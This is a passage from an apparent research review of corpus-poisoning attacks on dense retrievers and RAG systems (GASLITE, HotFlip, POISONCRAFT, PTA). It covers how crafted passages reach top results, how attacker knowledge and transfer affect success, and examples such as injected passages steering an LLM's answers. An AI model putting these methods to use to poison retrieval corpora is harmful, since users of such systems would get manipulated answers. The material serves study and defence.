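An attacker who knows the exact query may hardly need an optimiser. On Arctic, copying the query into the passage comes within ten points of GASLITE, because the query's own words put the passage close to it. An attacker who knows only the concept has to aim at a centroid, and there may be no existing text with a vector near it. What the attacker gains from knowing the concept then depends on the optimiser. On Arctic, one passage yields nothing with copying, 16% with the older method and 51% with GASLITE.

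A stronger optimiser does not always beat copying, though. Copying did better than the older method on Arctic against the broad mixture and on E5 for a known query.

### Limits set by the queries and by the optimiser

A low success rate can mean that the queries are too varied for the number of passages, or that the optimiser failed to find good text. Ben-Tov and Sharif separate these causes with a simulated "perfect" attack, which places vectors exactly at the cluster centroids. When the simulation misses queries, it is mostly because the clusters are too spread out. The gap between the simulation and GASLITE shows how much success the attack loses by turning vectors into text that must also carry the malicious message.

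In the concept attacks with ten passages, GASLITE achieved most of the simulated attack's success on every retriever, so a better optimiser would add little there unless it also chose better targets than the centroids. Against the broad mixture, how far GASLITE falls short of the simulated attack depends on the retriever. The table shows four retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested on both MSMARCO and Natural Questions. Each attack used 100 passages, and the attacker's queries came from the same collection as the test queries.

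| Retriever | MSMARCO, GASLITE | MSMARCO, simulated | Natural Questions, GASLITE | Natural Questions, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 53.9% | 62.0% | 73.1% | 73.5% |
| ANCE | 12.9% | 39.0% | 41.3% | 69.6% |
| E5 | 9.5% | 47.1% | 45.4% | 85.1% |
| MiniLM | 0.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% | 5.1% |

On MiniLM, even the simulated attack succeeds on only 1.3% of MSMARCO queries, so the main obstacle is the variety of the queries. The attacker would need many more passages or a narrower target. On E5, the simulated attack succeeds five times as often as GASLITE with the same queries and number of passages. On Arctic, GASLITE succeeds on 18.6% of MSMARCO queries and the simulation on 81.1%. For these two retrievers, GASLITE's low success against the broad mixture does not show that the attacker needs to know the subject of the queries, because a better optimiser might achieve much of the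 gain that comes from knowing it.

An attack can do better than the simulation, since centroids and k-means are not always the best choices. For retrievers that use the dot product, Ben-Tov and Sharif also set the length of the simulated vectors, at the 99th percentile of vector lengths for ordinary passages. GASLITE can produce longer vectors, and it did better than the simulation in the concept attacks on Contriever-MS. The simulation can also overestimate an attack's success, since there may be no text that begins with the malicious message and has the required vector.

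Both attacks do better on Natural Questions than on MSMARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this to MSMARCO's harder mix of queries. Corpus size may also matter, because the Natural Questions corpus has only 2.7 million passages, which leaves less competition.

### Why retrievers differ

With ten passages and a known concept, GASLITE's success ranges from 26.5% on aMPNet to 100% on Contriever. The attacker's knowledge also matters least on Contriever. Moving from a known query to the broad mixture lowers success by only about 6 points on Contriever but about 90 on E5, although the attacker also uses 100 passages instead of one. Many earlier papers on these attacks used Contriever as a victim, and Zhong and colleagues obtained their high transfer to financial questions on it. Such results are weak evidence of how much knowing the queries helps an attacker against other retrievers.

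Contriever's use of the dot product only partly explains this, because ANCE and mMPNet also use it and were harder to attack than Arctic, which uses cosine similarity. Contriever is also the only one of the nine retrievers not trained on MSMARCO. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that retrievers are more vulnerable on queries unlike those in their training data. Contriever-MS, which was trained on MSMARCO, was much less vulnerable to the broad attack.

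The long vectors that help attacks on dot-product retrievers also make the crafted passages easier to detect. On Contriever-MS, a filter that removed every passage whose vector was longer than any ordinary passage's caught GASLITE's passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif then changed the optimisation to penalise vector length, and this version still succeeded on 9.6% of queries after filtering.

Among the retrievers that use cosine similarity, E5 was consistently easier to attack than MiniLM. E5 gives even unrelated texts fairly similar vectors, a property called anisotropy, whereas MiniLM spreads them more evenly. When vectors are crowded together, a single passage can be close to more queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attacks tended to succeed more often on anisotropic models, but they did not test whether anisotropy is the cause.

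### Newer embedding models

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested three newer retrievers, two of them built on large language models. With one known query, GASLITE reached the top 10 every time on all three. It ranked first for every query on GTE-ModernBERT and for 96% of queries on both Qwen3-Embedding (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion). On Qwen3-Embedding, copying the query did slightly better, ranking first for 98%.

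With a known concept and ten passages, the attack succeeded 53.5% of the time on GTE-ModernBERT, 43.0% on Qwen3 and 20.3% on Stella. The average for the original nine models, excluding the two Contrievers, is about 54%. Ben-Tov and Sharif believe a better-tuned attack would do better on Stella, but they don't report a simulated attack for it, which would show how much room there is for improvement.

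*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests attacks on broad mixtures of queries against eight retrievers, six of them based on large language models. The attacker used the older type of optimiser to craft 10 or 50 passages from training queries, and success meant reaching the top 20 results for unseen queries. The attack never succeeded on any of three datasets against GTE, a retriever with 7 billion parameters. Its success rate ranged from 0% to 11% on the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and from 49% to 99.5% on Contriever-MS.

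Despite the low figures, these newer models may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on Arctic, the older optimiser succeeded on only 2.1% of the broad queries, while the simulated attack succeeded on 81.1%. The older optimiser's results depend heavily on the set-up. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports 89.3% success against Contriever-MS with 50 passages on MSMARCO, while Ben-Tov and Sharif measured 2.3% with 100. They used a stricter cut-off, the top 10, and their passages had to carry a malicious message and survive conversion to text.

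### Access to the retriever

GASLITE is a white-box attack, so the attacker needs the retriever's weights to compute gradients. OpenWebUI, a popular chat application, uses the public retriever MiniLM by default, so an attacker can get its weights. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI and added ten passages they had already crafted from MSMARCO queries about Potter. They asked 20 new questions about how the books portray Harry. A crafted passage reached the top three results for 65% of the questions, compared with 5% for the malicious text alone. The language model's answers portrayed Harry negatively in 35% of cases. The attacker knew the subject and the retriever but had not seen these questions or built the passages for this corpus.

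An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's retriever can craft passages on another one, but these usually fail. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests, attacks transferred mainly between related models, such as Arctic and E5, and transferred less well for broad queries than for a known concept. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* reports less than 1% success for every pair of different retrievers, with broad queries and 50 passages. An attacker can avoid relying on transfer by using an optimiser that doesn't need the victim model's weights. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) adapted such an optimiser, originally designed to make language models produce forbidden content, and used it to attack a proprietary OpenAI embedding model.

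## Replacing queries the attacker cannot see

Most of the attacks described so far start from real search queries, which outsiders can rarely get because companies keep their search logs private. An attacker without a log needs to compute a centroid from something else. They can generate likely queries with a language model, collect shadow queries from a public source, or use documents, which a dense retriever places in the same vector space as queries.

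### Queries written by a language model

An attacker can generate queries with a language model, given only a subject or a document for it to write about. Ben-Tov and Sharif's threat model lets an attacker who knows only the concept generate the sample queries instead of collecting them, though their main results use real queries.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, built an attack on generated queries, but its aim is to hide a document from search, not to promote one. The attacker could be someone who edits a public wiki page. They can read the page and add about ten tokens to it, but they know nothing about the retriever or the rest of the corpus. They optimise the tokens on a surrogate, a version of the language model Qwen1.5 with 4 billion parameters, in three steps:

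1. A language model reads the document and writes queries that it might answer. Five different prompts make the queries varied. One asks for a practical problem that the document would help to solve, and another for a query with a similar meaning but few of the same words.
2. The optimiser changes the added tokens to make the document less similar to the generated query closest to it.
3. The optimiser then changes the words of the queries to make them more similar to the document again, and returns to step 2.

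The third step compensates for the small number of generated queries. If d′ is the altered document, 𝒳 the set of all texts on its topic and g(·) the surrogate's vector for a text, the attacker wants to

minimise over d′ the value of max₍X∈𝒳₎ sim(g(d′), g(X)).

Nobody can list every text on a topic, so the changing queries serve as a search for the one closest to the document.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on four collections of difficult questions. The table shows recall (the share of relevant documents that reach the top 50 results), averaged over the collections. Lower recall means a more successful attack. The two middle columns show results from a standard token optimiser on the same surrogate.

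| Retriever | No attack | Standard optimiser, exact query | Standard optimiser, generated queries | Full method, generated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (7 billion parameters) | 44.2% | 42.4% | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 42.2% | 42.1% | 40.8% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 40.2% | 40.9% | 39.9% |

With the standard optimiser, knowing the exact query lowers recall on Qwen1.5 by 1.8 points, while generated queries have no effect. On the other two retrievers, exact and generated queries give results less than a point apart. This similarity is weak evidence that generated queries are a good replacement, because the standard optimiser achieves little with either.

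The full method does better than the standard optimiser given the exact query, even though its attacker knows less. Li and colleagues credit most of this improvement to the changing queries. On Qwen1.5, however, the changing queries lowered recall only from 44.2% to 43.4%. Comparing texts by the vectors in the surrogate's first layer instead of its last lowered it further, to 37.5%. The attack grew stronger when the number of generated queries rose from five to ten, but some results got worse from ten to fifteen.

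The full method lowered recall on all seven retrievers that Li and colleagues tested, by 0.4 to 6.7 points. The drop was largest on Qwen1.5, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, and smallest on Qwen3-Embedding.

These results provide little evidence about promotion. An attacker can hide a document by moving its vector in any direction away from the queries, but a promoted document has to end up close to them. When Li and colleagues reversed the attack to promote a randomly chosen document for every query in the economics collection, the document's recall rose only from 0.23% to 0.60%.

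### Shadow queries sorted by topic

*POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses shadow queries to make a RAG system recommend the attacker's website in an otherwise correct answer. Each crafted passage contains an instruction to recommend the site, the ten most frequent words in the shadow queries, and an optimised string. GPT-4o helps sort the shadow queries into 14 topics, and each topic receives crafted passages in proportion to its number of queries. Each string is optimised for a batch of only four queries from the same topic.

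Shao and colleagues describe an attacker who doesn't know the content or topic of users' queries. However, their shadow queries are a random 20% of each benchmark's test questions, and they test the attack on the other 80%. This attacker therefore has a sample from the victim's own query distribution, as in Ben-Tov and Sharif's "Knows (Almost) Nothing" setting. The results show what an attacker can do with a small but representative sample, but they don't show how well questions from an unrelated source would work.

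The sample contained 690 questions from Natural Questions and 1,481 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The table shows the share of test questions for which a crafted passage reached the top 10 when GPT-4o-mini was the language model.

| Method | Natural Questions, Contriever | Natural Questions, SimCSE | HotpotQA, Contriever | HotpotQA, SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
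| Copying shadow queries | 7.9% | 2.2% | 85.8% | 61.8% |
| Older optimiser (Zhong and colleagues) | 18.8% | 11.9% | 90.0% | 71.3% |
| POISONCRAFT | 47.1% | 23.3% | 98.1% | 80.4% |

In both benchmarks, the shadow queries are random samples of the test questions, so they represent them equally well. But POISONCRAFT succeeds on more than twice as many questions in HotpotQA as in Natural Questions. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of Natural Questions. The copying results support this explanation, since text copied from HotpotQA's shadow queries is often close enough to a different question to reach its top 10.

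The attack needs many crafted passages. Shao and colleagues set the number at 0.5% of the corpus, which is about 13,400 passages for Natural Questions, or 19 for every shadow query. Their results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues got one passage into Contriever's top 20 results for 84.2% of these questions, but the version of their attack that Shao and colleagues ran reached the top 20 for only 24.4%. That version had far fewer queries to learn from, and its passages had to include an instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

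Knowing the common words in the queries adds little. POISONCRAFT's success on Natural Questions with Contriever fell from 47.1% to 43.7% without those words, and to zero without the optimised string. Shao and colleagues did not remove the sorting by topic in this test, so how much the sorting contributes is unknown.

Success also differed between the 14 topics. On Natural Questions, it was highest for music and high for sports, entertainment and gaming, while science, economics and literature were harder to attack. The number of shadow queries does not explain this pattern, since the attacker had only 32 on music but 83 on science and 71 on literature. Shao and colleagues suggest that topics with broader or more changeable queries are more vulnerable because their queries share more words with the crafted passages. This fits poorly with their view that diverse queries make Natural Questions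 harder to attack than HotpotQA, and they did not measure the diversity of each topic.

### The corpus in place of queries

Some attackers can read the corpus but have no queries, for example when a search system runs on Wikipedia. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* tests an attack for this case. HotFlip is the token-replacement method behind Zhong and colleagues' attack. The researchers kept the method but divided the corpus into clusters with k-means and computed the target from passages instead of queries:

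maximise Ē_p(C) · E_p(a),

where a is the crafted passage, C a batch of passages from one cluster, and Ē_p(C) the average of their vectors.

A corpus usually covers the subjects that its users ask about, but not in the same proportions. A thousand passages may cover a subject nobody searches for, and an attacker using k-means will still aim crafted passages at them. The researchers suggest that a real attacker could learn about the corpus by entering queries and recording the results. In the experiment, however, they clustered the whole corpus, which is more than such an attacker would see.

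In tests on both ArguAna (8,674 argumentative passages) and FiQA (57,638 financial passages), crafted passages reached the top 20 for more than 80% of the queries on Contriever and Contriever-ms. These passages made up just 0.01% of each corpus, about one passage in ArguAna and six in FiQA. The attack had very little effect on Dragon+ and two versions of DPR.

It is hard to tell how much less often the attack succeeds without real queries, because the researchers ran it with real queries on other collections. On Natural Questions, one passage built from real queries reached the top 20 for 73% to 80% of the questions on Contriever, depending on the implementation, and for 45% to 48% on Contriever-ms. (Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.5% for Contriever-ms, which the researchers suspect is a misprint.) But the Natural Questions corpus has 2.7 million passages, so a crafted passage must outrank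 far more passages there than in ArguAna.

The failure on DPR probably has little to do with the missing queries. Even with real queries and 50 passages, the attack succeeded on only 7% to 12% of the Natural Questions test set against the version of DPR trained on that collection. The researchers describe the attack on Dragon+ as effective when it used real queries, so knowing the queries may matter more for that model, although the change of collection could also explain the difference.

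ArguAna's passages are an unusually good replacement for its queries because the two are similar. Each query is an argument for which the system has to find a counterargument, and queries average 193 words compared with 167 for the passages. FiQA's queries are ordinary questions of about 11 words. The attack worked on both datasets with Contriever, probably because the crafted passages had very long vectors that needed to point only roughly towards the queries.

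### One document in place of its queries

An attacker can also start from a single existing document. If a crafted passage had the same vector as that document, it would have the same similarity to every query and would appear beside the document whenever a search returned it. The attacker would reach everyone who made such a search without needing to know their queries.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, tried to write nonsense text with nearly the same vector as a chosen document. They first trained a network to turn the retriever's token vectors back into text. For each document, they then trained a small second network to alter the vectors, with the objective

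minimise L_distance − min(L_words, 5).

L_distance measures how far the altered vectors are from the original vectors, and L_words measures how much the resulting words differ from the originals. The limit of 5 keeps the second term from dominating. The attack uses no queries and takes about two minutes per document.

To test it on the retriever SimLM, the researchers took up to 100 queries from each of six datasets and chose the document that ranked first for each query. They made a nonsense version of that document, added it to the corpus and checked where it ranked for the same query. These are the averages over the six datasets:

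| Method | Top 10 | Top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing 30% of the tokens at random | 16% | 32% |
| HotFlip, aimed at the same document | 60% | 67% |
| Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues' method | 42% | 67% |

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues call their method comparable to HotFlip. This is true for the top 50, but HotFlip did better in the top 10 on all six datasets. The new method's main advantages are its speed and more natural-looking text, which is harder to filter out.

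They also report a 98.4% success rate on one dataset, TREC DL 2019, but by a lenient measure. An attack succeeds if the crafted document ranks above the lowest-ranked relevant document, and each query in that dataset has about 95 relevant documents. Adding random noise to the vectors succeeded 73.5% of the time by this measure.

The attacker in this test has some indirect knowledge of the query, because the researchers used the query to choose the document. An attacker who picks a document for its subject cannot be sure that it will rank first for the queries that arrive. The researchers therefore also tested an attacker who clusters the corpus and copies the document nearest to each cluster's centre. Success generally rose with the number of clusters. It was highest on Touché-2020, a collection of debate arguments, and the researchers suggest that this is because each Touché-2020 query has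 many relevant documents.

### Captions that share a keyword

Sometimes the attacker knows a word that the query will contain. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) gives the example of a seller who knows that shoppers will search for handbags but not the exact wording they will use, such as "red leather handbag". The seller alters a product photo slightly so that it appears for all of these searches. This is possible because models such as ImageBind map images and text to vectors in a shared space.

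Zhang and colleagues' Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA) collects captions that contain the keyword and maximises the altered image's average similarity to them. Like GASLITE, it therefore aims at a centroid, whereas the older Illusion Attack aims at a single caption. In the test, they gave the attacker some captions from the photo collection MSCOCO and used others as queries. They also varied the number of keywords the attacker knows. The table shows how often the altered image ranked first.

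| Known keywords | Attack | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boat | Illusion Attack | 12.5% | 17.4% | 6.4% |
| boat | PTA | 69.9% | 89.0% | 23.3% |
| boat, person | Illusion Attack | 12.9% | 21.8% | 6.1% |
| boat, person | PTA | 68.6% | 88.3% | 25.4% |
| boat, person, car | Illusion Attack | 34.9% | 49.0% | 19.9% |
| boat, person, car | PTA | 80.4% | 88.0% | 53.1% |

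Zhang and colleagues write that PTA improves steadily as the attacker learns more keywords. It improves steadily on One-PEACE, but on LanguageBind it stays level, and on ImageBind it dips slightly at two keywords before rising. A second keyword makes little difference on any of the models. The improvement at three keywords may not come from knowledge alone, because captions that mention a boat, a person and a car are probably more alike than captions that mention a boat. Adding keywords may therefore make the victim's queries easier to cover, as well as giving the attacker more information about them.

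Using many captions makes a much bigger difference. When the attacker knows only "boat", replacing one caption with a set raises success on ImageBind from 12.5% to 69.9%. Choosing the single caption more carefully helps less. In another test on ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues ran the Illusion Attack with the caption closest to the centroid, chosen from a pool of 5,000. It succeeded 18.1% of the time, compared with 14.1% for a random caption and 49.0% for PTA.

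### Does a closer replacement work better?

Across the search attacks, replacements closer to the victim's queries didn't consistently lead to more success. POISONCRAFT's shadow queries come from the test set itself, yet its attack on Contriever, using thousands of passages, reached the top 10 for only 47% of Natural Questions queries. The corpus clusters contain no queries, yet a handful of passages built from them reached the top 20 for more than 80% of queries on the same retriever. The much smaller collections and the more generous cut-off account for some of this difference. The retriever also matters, since the corpus clusters that worked on Contriever failed on DPR.

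A fair comparison has to keep the model and the task the same. Zhang and colleagues did this on ImageBind, taking the attacker's texts either from the victim's dataset or from a different one covering the same concepts. They measured the distance between the attacker's texts and the victim's with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions. Besides retrieval, they tested classification, where the model labels an image by matching it to a text such as "a photo of an elephant".

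| Task | Attacker's texts | Distance | Illusion Attack | PTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Same dataset | 0.01 | 14.1% | 55.8% |
| Retrieval | Other dataset | 0.07 | 4.4% | 43.6% |
| Classification | Same dataset | 0.02 | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Classification | Other dataset | 0.17 | 87.5% | 99.7% |

In retrieval, both attacks work better when the replacement texts are closer to the victim's queries. In classification, PTA works just as well with texts from the other dataset, even though they are much further away. The texts for one class lie close together, so an image aimed at their centre can miss it by some distance and still match them. PTA's success rate in classification is also near 100%, which could hide a small drop.

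The number of texts matters as well as their source. With few texts, error in estimating the source's centroid can matter more than the source's distance from the victim's queries. In a retrieval test on ImageBind, PTA succeeded 8.5% of the time with one ordinary caption and 67.3% with twenty. When Zhang and colleagues used twenty captions from a narrow context, such as only those that mention a forest as well as an elephant, PTA succeeded 62.3% of the time, still far more often than with one ordinary caption. When they tested only queries far from the attacker's material, the success rate with twenty ordinary captions fell to 46.8%.

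The same pattern appears when a language model writes the texts. Zhang and colleagues compared standard classification prompts with elaborate ChatGPT-style ones, such as a description of a majestic elephant in a savanna. They counted an attack as successful only if it also evaded an anomaly detector. The elaborate style lowered the success rate from 86.0% to 78.9% with one prompt, but changed it by less than one percentage point with ten.

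They also prove a lower limit on how similar the altered image is to an unseen query:

similarity to the query ≥ B − h.

B is the image's lowest similarity to any of the attacker's texts, and h is the distance from the query's vector to the nearest weighted average of the texts' vectors. If h is zero, the image's similarity to the query is guaranteed to be at least B. However, all the vectors have length 1, and an average of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. So h is zero only if the query has the same vector as one of the texts, and the guarantee is weaker for any other query.

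Varied queries are harder to attack even when the attacker's sample matches them perfectly. In a test on ImageNet by Zhang and colleagues, attacks built on one standard prompt template succeeded 99.6% of the time when the victim used the same template, but 80.5% of the time when the victim used 80 different templates. Building the attack on those 80 templates raised the success rate only from 80.5% to 83.6%, so most of the loss came from the variety of the victim's prompts rather than the mismatch between the attacker's and victim's templates.

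## Search attacks built on one domain and used on another

An attacker with no data from the victim's domain can still optimise an attack on another collection and hope it transfers. Zhong and colleagues tested this in 2023. They crafted 50 passages of 50 tokens each against the retriever Contriever, one for each k-means cluster of the training questions in Natural Questions. They inserted the same passages into the corpora of eight other collections and counted a success when at least one passage reached the top 20. They also ran the experiment with MSMARCO as the source.

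| Target collection | Passages in its corpus | Built on Natural Questions | Built on MSMARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (questions answered from Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 99.4% (matched) | 98.7% |
| MSMARCO (web search queries) | 8.8 million | 95.3% | 98.6% (matched) |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 5.2 million | 100% | 100% |
| FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) | 5.4 million | 97.9% | 86.4% |
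| Quora (questions from a public forum) | 522,000 | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| TREC-COVID (biomedical searches) | 171,000 | 90.0% | 100% |
| FiQA (financial questions) | 58,000 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| SCIDOCS (finding papers that a paper cites) | 26,000 | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| ArguAna (finding counterarguments) | 8,700 | 69.6% | 69.8% |

Only Natural Questions and MSMARCO also have results for attacks built on their own data. Building the attack on other data lowered its success rate by 0.7 percentage points on Natural Questions and 3.3 on MSMARCO. With 50 passages, however, all of these rates are so close to 100% that they could hardly show a larger disadvantage.

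For the other targets, a low rate could come from the wrong source or from a difficult target, and we can't tell which from the table alone. On ArguAna, the source seems to matter. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, about one passage aimed at clusters of ArguAna's own passages reached the top 20 for more than 80% of the queries, whereas 50 passages built on Natural Questions did so for 69.6%. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments, while questions in Natural Questions average nine words.

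The choice of source also mattered on FEVER, where passages built on Wikipedia questions did 11.5 points better than passages built on web searches. The 10-point gap on TREC-COVID is less reliable because that collection has only 50 queries, so the gap amounts to five queries.

The passages in this experiment carried no message, which made the attacker's task easier. When Zhong and colleagues required each passage to start with a false claim about chemtrails, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to 11.7% with one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% with ten. They did not test whether those passages transfer to other domains.

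Changing the retriever stopped the attack almost completely, even when the domain stayed the same. Passages built to attack Contriever had near-zero success rates on other dense retrievers and never succeeded against BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by matching words. *Reproducing HotFlip* tested transfer between pairs of seven dense retrievers, and most of the success rates were 0.0%.

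### Does overlap between the domains explain the transfer?

Natural Questions covers many subjects, so some of its questions may resemble the target's queries. The crafted passages contain words related to the subjects of their clusters. For example, one built from a cluster with many basketball questions includes "rookie", "bulls" and "baskets". A passage built for questions about money might therefore rank highly for the finance questions in FiQA.

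Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by inserting one passage at a time. For each test query, they followed these steps:

1. Find the training question whose vector is most similar to the test query's.
2. From the 50 crafted passages, pick the one most similar to that training question.
3. Insert only that passage and check whether it reaches the top 20 for the test query.

In a second version, they assigned the test query to one of the 50 clusters and inserted the passage built for that cluster.

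| Target | All 50 passages | Passage for the nearest training question | Passage for the assigned cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.4% | 93.9% | 94.2% |
| HotpotQA | 100% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Quora | 97.2% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| FiQA | 94.1% | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| FEVER | 97.9% | 63.9% | 82.3% |
| SCIDOCS | 76.1% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| ArguAna | 69.6% | 23.5% | 22.2% |

If overlap explained the transfer, the passage built for the most similar questions would account for nearly all of the success. It does on HotpotQA, and Zhong and colleagues attribute this to both collections asking factual questions about Wikipedia. On SCIDOCS, that passage accounts for only a third of the success, and for about half of the queries the attack worked only because of passages built for less similar questions. FEVER also draws on Wikipedia, but its success falls by 34 points in the first version of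 the test. FEVER's queries are claims instead of questions, so sharing a subject may not be enough when the form of the query differs.

The test changes the number of passages as well as their subject. Even on Natural Questions, going from 50 passages to one lowers attack success by more than five points. The test lacks a control with a single passage chosen without regard to the query, which would show how much of the remaining success comes from similarity of subject.

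*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* allows a rough comparison. It used HotFlip to optimise one passage for all of Natural Questions at once. That passage reached the top 20 for 79.0% of queries on Quora, 69.7% on FiQA and 27.0% on SCIDOCS, compared with 81.0%, 74.5% and 25.2% for the passages chosen by similarity.

The comparison is imperfect because the general passages were shorter, at 30 tokens, they were tested in smaller corpora, and their success on SCIDOCS varied widely between runs. Still, the results are so close that choosing the passage by subject may add little on Contriever. If so, most of the transfer comes from passages that score well against almost any query.

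### Long vectors

On retrievers that use the dot product, a passage with an unusually long vector can do this, because the ranking for a given query depends on

‖E_p(p)‖ · cos θ,

the length of the passage's vector times the cosine of its angle to the query. No passage can point straight at many different queries at once, so Zhong and colleagues argue that the attacker should mainly aim for length.

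Attackers can increase the length of a passage's vector more on some retrievers than on others. *Reproducing HotFlip* compares crafted and normal passages in ArguAna, using the attack that needs no queries. On Contriever, the crafted passages had vectors of length 8.51, against 1.69 for normal passages. On Dragon+, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65.

At these lengths, a crafted passage on Contriever outranks a normal one whenever its cosine to the query is more than 1.69/8.51, or about 20%, of the normal passage's cosine. A crafted passage 78 degrees from the query outranks even a normal passage that points exactly at the query. A change of domain therefore does little harm to the attack unless it moves the queries to nearly 90 degrees or more from the crafted passage. On Dragon+, the crafted passage needs about 93% of the normal passage's cosine, which is difficult to reach without knowing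 the domain.

Zhong and colleagues tested how vector length affects the attack by shortening every Contriever passage vector that exceeded a limit. The attack on Natural Questions succeeded on 99.4% of queries with no limit, 7.2% with a limit of 2.25 and 0.6% with a limit of 1.75. It never succeeded when the retriever scored passages by vector direction alone. The limit of 1.75 lowered the retriever's normal accuracy only from 56.7% to 53.4%.

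These passages therefore needed long vectors even in the domain they were built for. They would probably need them at least as much in other domains, but Zhong and colleagues did not test that, nor did they re-optimise the passages to account for the shortened vectors. An attacker who expects a limit on vector length can optimise for direction instead, as GASLITE does on retrievers that use cosine similarity.

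### Crowded vectors

The other possible cause of transfer is anisotropy, or the crowding of vectors, which is greater in E5 than in MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that the average cosine similarity between search queries and unrelated toxic statements was 0.69 on E5 and 0.02 on MiniLM.

If two randomly chosen queries have an average cosine of 0.7, a passage pointing along the centroid of a large set of queries has an average cosine of √0.7, or about 0.84, with them. If that average is 0.02 instead, the passage reaches only 0.14. When the source and target domains' queries cluster around the same direction, a passage aimed at the source's centroid is also similar to the target's queries. Ben-Tov and Sharif link this to hubness, where one vector is highly similar to an unusually large number of others.

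Crowding helps the attacker less than length does, because genuine passages also lie near the same direction. In the earlier example about Hopalong Cassidy's horse, the best genuine passage had a cosine of 0.91 with the query on E5. A passage at 0.84 would rank below it, and possibly below many others. To reach the top 10, the crafted passage also has to match what distinguishes the query from other queries, so the attacker needs to know something about the domain. This is consistent with GASLITE's much lower success against the broad mixture on E5 than on Contriever.

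Some retrievers that use the dot product give an attacker less room to raise a passage's score than Contriever does. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's attacks on single known queries, passages containing the query's own words had an average dot product with the query of 1.41 on Contriever, while GASLITE's passages averaged 3.45. On ANCE, the averages were 710 and 719, and even unrelated text averaged 698. An optimised passage on ANCE can outscore ordinary text by only a few per cent.

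Vector length also makes results on Contriever a poor basis for general claims. A long vector works about equally well whichever domain supplied the training queries, so a domain mismatch weakens the attack only a little on Contriever, but it may weaken it much more on a retriever that ranks by direction. Ben-Tov and Sharif also call Contriever unrepresentative and recommend testing attacks on retrievers with different similarity measures and differently shaped vector spaces.

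### Other retrievers and the size of the corpus

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* reports the same kind of transfer on several retrievers. Its attack, AGGD, searches for replacement tokens at every position in the passage, while HotFlip tries one random position at a time. The researchers inserted a single passage and cut the test corpora to 10,000 passages each, because success depends on corpus size. The table shows how often the passage reached the top 20 results. "DPR" means the version of that retriever trained on several datasets.

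| Source | Target | Contriever | Contriever-MS | ANCE | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions (matched) | 92.5% | 63.5% | 80.9% | 6.9% |
| Natural Questions | Quora | 73.9% | 25.1% | 77.7% | 4.9% |
| Natural Questions | FiQA | 64.9% | 4.9% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Natural Questions | SCIDOCS | 21.1% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 0.9% |
| MSMARCO | MSMARCO (matched) | 85.5% | 24.4% | 93.6% | 12.8% |
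| MSMARCO | Quora | 86.9% | 18.8% | 91.1% | 22.3% |
| MSMARCO | FiQA | 86.5% | 15.7% | 18.0% | 3.6% |
| MSMARCO | SCIDOCS | 23.2% | 14.3% | 31.9% | 3.9% |

The high transfer to financial questions is mostly specific to Contriever, where a passage built on Natural Questions keeps about 70% of its success when used on FiQA. On ANCE, success falls from 80.9% to 6.3%, and on Contriever-MS from 63.5% to 4.9%. Transfer can still be high on another retriever when the target suits the attack. On ANCE, success on Quora is almost as high as on Natural Questions.

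Some target domains are easier to attack than others, so the drop in success from source to target does not by itself measure the effect of the mismatch. On DPR, the passage built on MSMARCO succeeded on 22.3% of Quora questions and 12.8% of MSMARCO queries. Measuring how much the attacker's lack of Quora questions weakened the attack would require comparing it with one built on those questions.

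The effect of corpus size also depends on the retriever. With one HotFlip passage on Contriever, Zhong and colleagues reached the top 20 for 84.2% of Natural Questions queries in the full corpus of 2.7 million passages. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* reports 91.1% for the same method in the sample of 10,000. On ANCE, the rates were 1.0% in the full corpus and 65.7% in the sample.

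Vector length would explain this difference. On Contriever, a passage with a very long vector outranks nearly everything, however large the corpus. On ANCE, the crafted passage has only a small lead, so a corpus of millions is likely to contain 20 passages that beat it. A random sample of 10,000 passages would also leave out the genuine answers to most questions, unless the researchers deliberately kept them. The 77.7% transfer from Natural Questions to Quora on ANCE might therefore be considerably lower in Quora's full corpus of 522,000 passages.

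In Zhong and colleagues' table, the two smallest corpora, ArguAna and SCIDOCS, have the lowest success rates, so small corpora do not explain the high transfer. If anything, their small size makes the loss in transfer look smaller, since the same adversarial passages would have to outrank more text in a corpus as large as that of Natural Questions.

### From broad sources to narrow targets

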